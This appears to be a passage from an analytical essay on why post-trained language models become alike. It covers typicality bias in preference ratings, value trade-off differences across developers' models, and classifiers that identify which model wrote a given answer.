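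The effect on long answers can still be substantial, because their total log-probabilities differ by large amounts. In the HelpSteer data, an answer one standard deviation more typical than the alternative had 1.42 times the odds of a higher rating, which corresponds to a reward lead of 0.35. At the optimum, this lead doubles the odds of the more typical answer when β is 0.5 and multiplies them by about 33 when β is 0.1.

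How much of this reflects a preference for familiar text is less certain. Two answers with equal correctness ratings can differ in clarity or completeness, and a base model may well give higher probabilities to clearer writing. The regression did not adjust for HelpSteer's coherence and verbosity ratings. If longer answers contain more predictable text, part of the apparent bias could be the well-known preference for length.

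Zhang, Yu and colleagues also checked 2,500 pairs from each of four other datasets against five base models. The chosen answer was more probable than the rejected one in about 54–62% of pairs. The researchers interpret this as a bias of human annotators, but GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and ArmoRM labelled most of the Skywork pairs. AI judges therefore also seem to favour typical text, whether they learned this from people or in pretraining.

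### Whose idea of typical?

The formula explains why each model becomes less varied, but it does not by itself explain why two models would become alike. It raises each model's own distribution to a higher power, so models with different most likely answers become less similar. As base models, Llama 3.1 mostly compared time to a river, while Olmo 3 mostly compared it to a thief. The formula would make each model use its usual comparison even more often.

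Models converge if raters instead have a common sense of what is familiar, independent of the model in training. Call this distribution h. The bias then adds α × log h(y) to the reward, and the best policy among equally useful answers becomes

policy(y) ∝ reference(y) × h(y)^(α/β)

Suppose one model chooses answer A over answer B with 60% probability, and another does so with 40% probability. Raters find A more familiar, with h(A) = 0.7 and h(B) = 0.3. The table gives the probability of A under each version of the bias, again with α = 0.57.

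| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 40% |
| Typical for each model, β = 0.5 | 70% | 30% |
| Typical for each model, β = 0.1 | 94% | 6% |
| Familiar to raters, β = 0.5 | 80% | 64% |
| Familiar to raters, β = 0.1 | 99% | 99% |

The HelpSteer results give some support to the common version. The annotators' choices followed the probabilities of Llama and GLM about equally well, although different companies trained these models. Text that is typical for one large base model is probably typical for another and familiar to people, so the two versions often agree in practice, except where base models assign high probability to different text.

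*Verbalized Sampling* also tests closed models directly. Its remedy for repetitive answers is a prompt that asks for several answers with a probability for each. A model asked five times for a joke about cars told the same one each time, about a flat tyre and a fork in the road. Asked for a set of jokes with probabilities, it produced five different ones. In creative writing tests on models including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4, the prompt made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. The models could evidently still give varied answers after post-training, but it had changed which answer they were most likely to give. Typicality bias would have this effect, but so would SFT on conventional text.

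Pooled human ratings can make models alike only where most raters have the same preference, as they do for direct answers and visible structure. This is another limit on the explanation, because people in five countries varied widely in the values they wanted from an answer, while 21 language models all leaned toward the same ones.

### Different priorities under pressure

If common preferences strongly shaped closed models, the models should also make similar choices when two good aims conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues tested this with more than 300,000 requests that force a trade-off between two values. In one, a user asks for a paragraph telling the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will certainly halve costs. Five Claude models, five OpenAI models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 answered each request. Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale for each value, from 0 (strong opposition)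 to 6 (strong support), and used the scales to score every answer.

At least two of the 12 models disagreed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios. This is less striking given that the models form 66 pairs and disagreement in any one pair was enough to count. Most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios, about 23% of a set written to provoke such disagreement.

In the scenarios with high disagreement, priorities often followed the developer:

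| Models | Values they expressed more often |
|---|---|
| Claude | Ethical responsibility, intellectual integrity |
| OpenAI | Efficiency, professional and technical excellence |
| Gemini and Grok | Emotional depth, critical thinking |

Models from the same developer did not group together on some other values, such as business effectiveness and social equity, although individual models still differed by up to a factor of 4.5 in how often they expressed them. The researchers suspect that developers pay less attention to these values when they shape a model's character.

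The models also refused in different ways. OpenAI's o3 often declined without explanation, while Claude models usually gave a reason or suggested an alternative. Common preferences should have little influence on refusals, because public preference datasets conflict about them and developers write their own detailed rules.

The method tends to emphasise contrasts. The researchers counted values only in scenarios already selected for disagreement, and they asked Claude 4 Opus, one of the models under test, which values each model expressed distinctively. The counts show that priorities differ by developer, but not how often the differences would matter in ordinary use. They also don't identify the cause, which the researchers say could be pretraining data, alignment data or each company's written rules.

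The five OpenAI models also disagreed strongly with one another in more than 26,000 distinct scenarios, even though OpenAI trains them to follow the same published specification and they probably share much of their preference data.

### Classifiers that recognise a model

Ordinary answers also show which model wrote them. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 answers from each of several models, trained a classifier to identify the source using 10,000 answers per model, and tested it on the rest. They studied three groups of models. The first was GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, of which only DeepSeek-V3 had open weights at the time. The second was small open chat models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral series, and the third was their base models. They also altered the text to find out which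 features mattered.

| What the classifier received | Five leading chat models | Four open chat models | Four base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Formatting marks only | 73.1% | 77.7% | 38.5% |
| Paraphrase by another model | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% | 74.0% |
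| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |
| Expected from guessing | 20% | 25% | 25% |

The models differ in word choice and layout. Their content also differs to some extent, since the source of a response is still recognisable more than half the time after another model summarises it. GPT-4o often opened with "certainly", while Claude referred back to the user's text with "based on" and used less bold type and fewer headings.

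High accuracy means that the models differ consistently, but they can still be very similar. Suppose each of nine unrelated habits appears in 70% of one model's answers and 30% of another's. Guessing the source from one habit is right 70% of the time, and a majority vote over all nine is right 90% of the time. The two models could still give the same advice in nearly every answer. Direct comparisons show a moderate gap. Two answers to the same prompt had an average word overlap of 0.50 if they came from different models and 0.66 if they came from the same model, on a scale where 1 means identical words.

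Base models format so little that formatting alone hardly identifies them. After post-training, nearly all models use lists and bold text, but each in a recognisable way. A shared preference for structure could explain why this formatting is so common, while each developer's data and instructions determine how each model uses it.

The classifier can also be used to test what makes models alike. Sun and colleagues used SFT to train a Llama and a Gemma base model on the same ChatGPT conversations. The classifier then told the two apart with 59.8% accuracy, against a comparison figure of 96.5% and 50% for guessing. They also trained two copies of one Qwen base model, each on answers from a different chat model, and the classifier told the copies apart with 98.9% accuracy. Training on the same text can thus nearly erase the stylistic difference between two model families. The researchers did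 not run the same test with shared preference pairs, which would show how much common judgements make models alike without common text.

In another experiment, the researchers left one model out of the classifier's training data and recorded which of the other models it attributed the missing model's answers to. It attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT, which was also its most common choice for answers from Claude and Gemini. The other developers might have trained on ChatGPT's text, directly or through web pages that contain it. Or ChatGPT's style may lie in the middle of the group, making it the default choice when the classifier has to pick one. When the researchers left out ChatGPT, the classifier attributed 55.9% of its answers to Microsoft's Phi-4, a model trained on large amounts of synthetic text. The closest match therefore does not show which model learned from which.

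### Which similarities common preferences could explain

Common preferences most plausibly explain broad habits that raters reward in many datasets and that base models do not show by default. Structured layout fits this description best. Direct answers and a confident tone are also good candidates, since both HH-RLHF's annotators and newer reward models penalised expressions of uncertainty. Models would tend to develop such habits whether or not their developers exchanged data, because separate groups of raters would reward the same things.

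Common preferences can explain at most part of why models repeat the same choices, such as naming an oak when asked for a tree, because base models already tend to rank the common answer first. A preference for familiar answers would make that answer more dominant, and it could lead a model with an unusual top answer to give the common one, but it would not explain why so many models rank the same answer first before preference training.

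Identical wording, such as the advertising phrases that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 shared, is harder to attribute to preferences. Raters may like such phrases, but preference training only selects among phrases that a model already tends to write. Both models must therefore have given the shared phrases a fair probability before that training, most likely because they learned from similar advertisements or from text by other models.

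Common preferences also cannot explain how closed models differ by developer, such as Claude's emphasis on ethical responsibility or o3's blunt refusals. These differences show that a company's own data and rules can outweigh any tastes its raters share with others, at least on matters the company focuses on.

Developers of closed models could test whether common preferences explain their models' similarity, and they wouldn't have to release their data. If each developer scored the same set of answers with its private reward model and published only the scores, outsiders could check whether the scores match one another more closely than they match human judgments. Christian and colleagues found that pattern in ten open reward models. If the set included pairs of equally good answers that differ only in length, layout or familiarity, the scores would also show which preferences the companies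 share.
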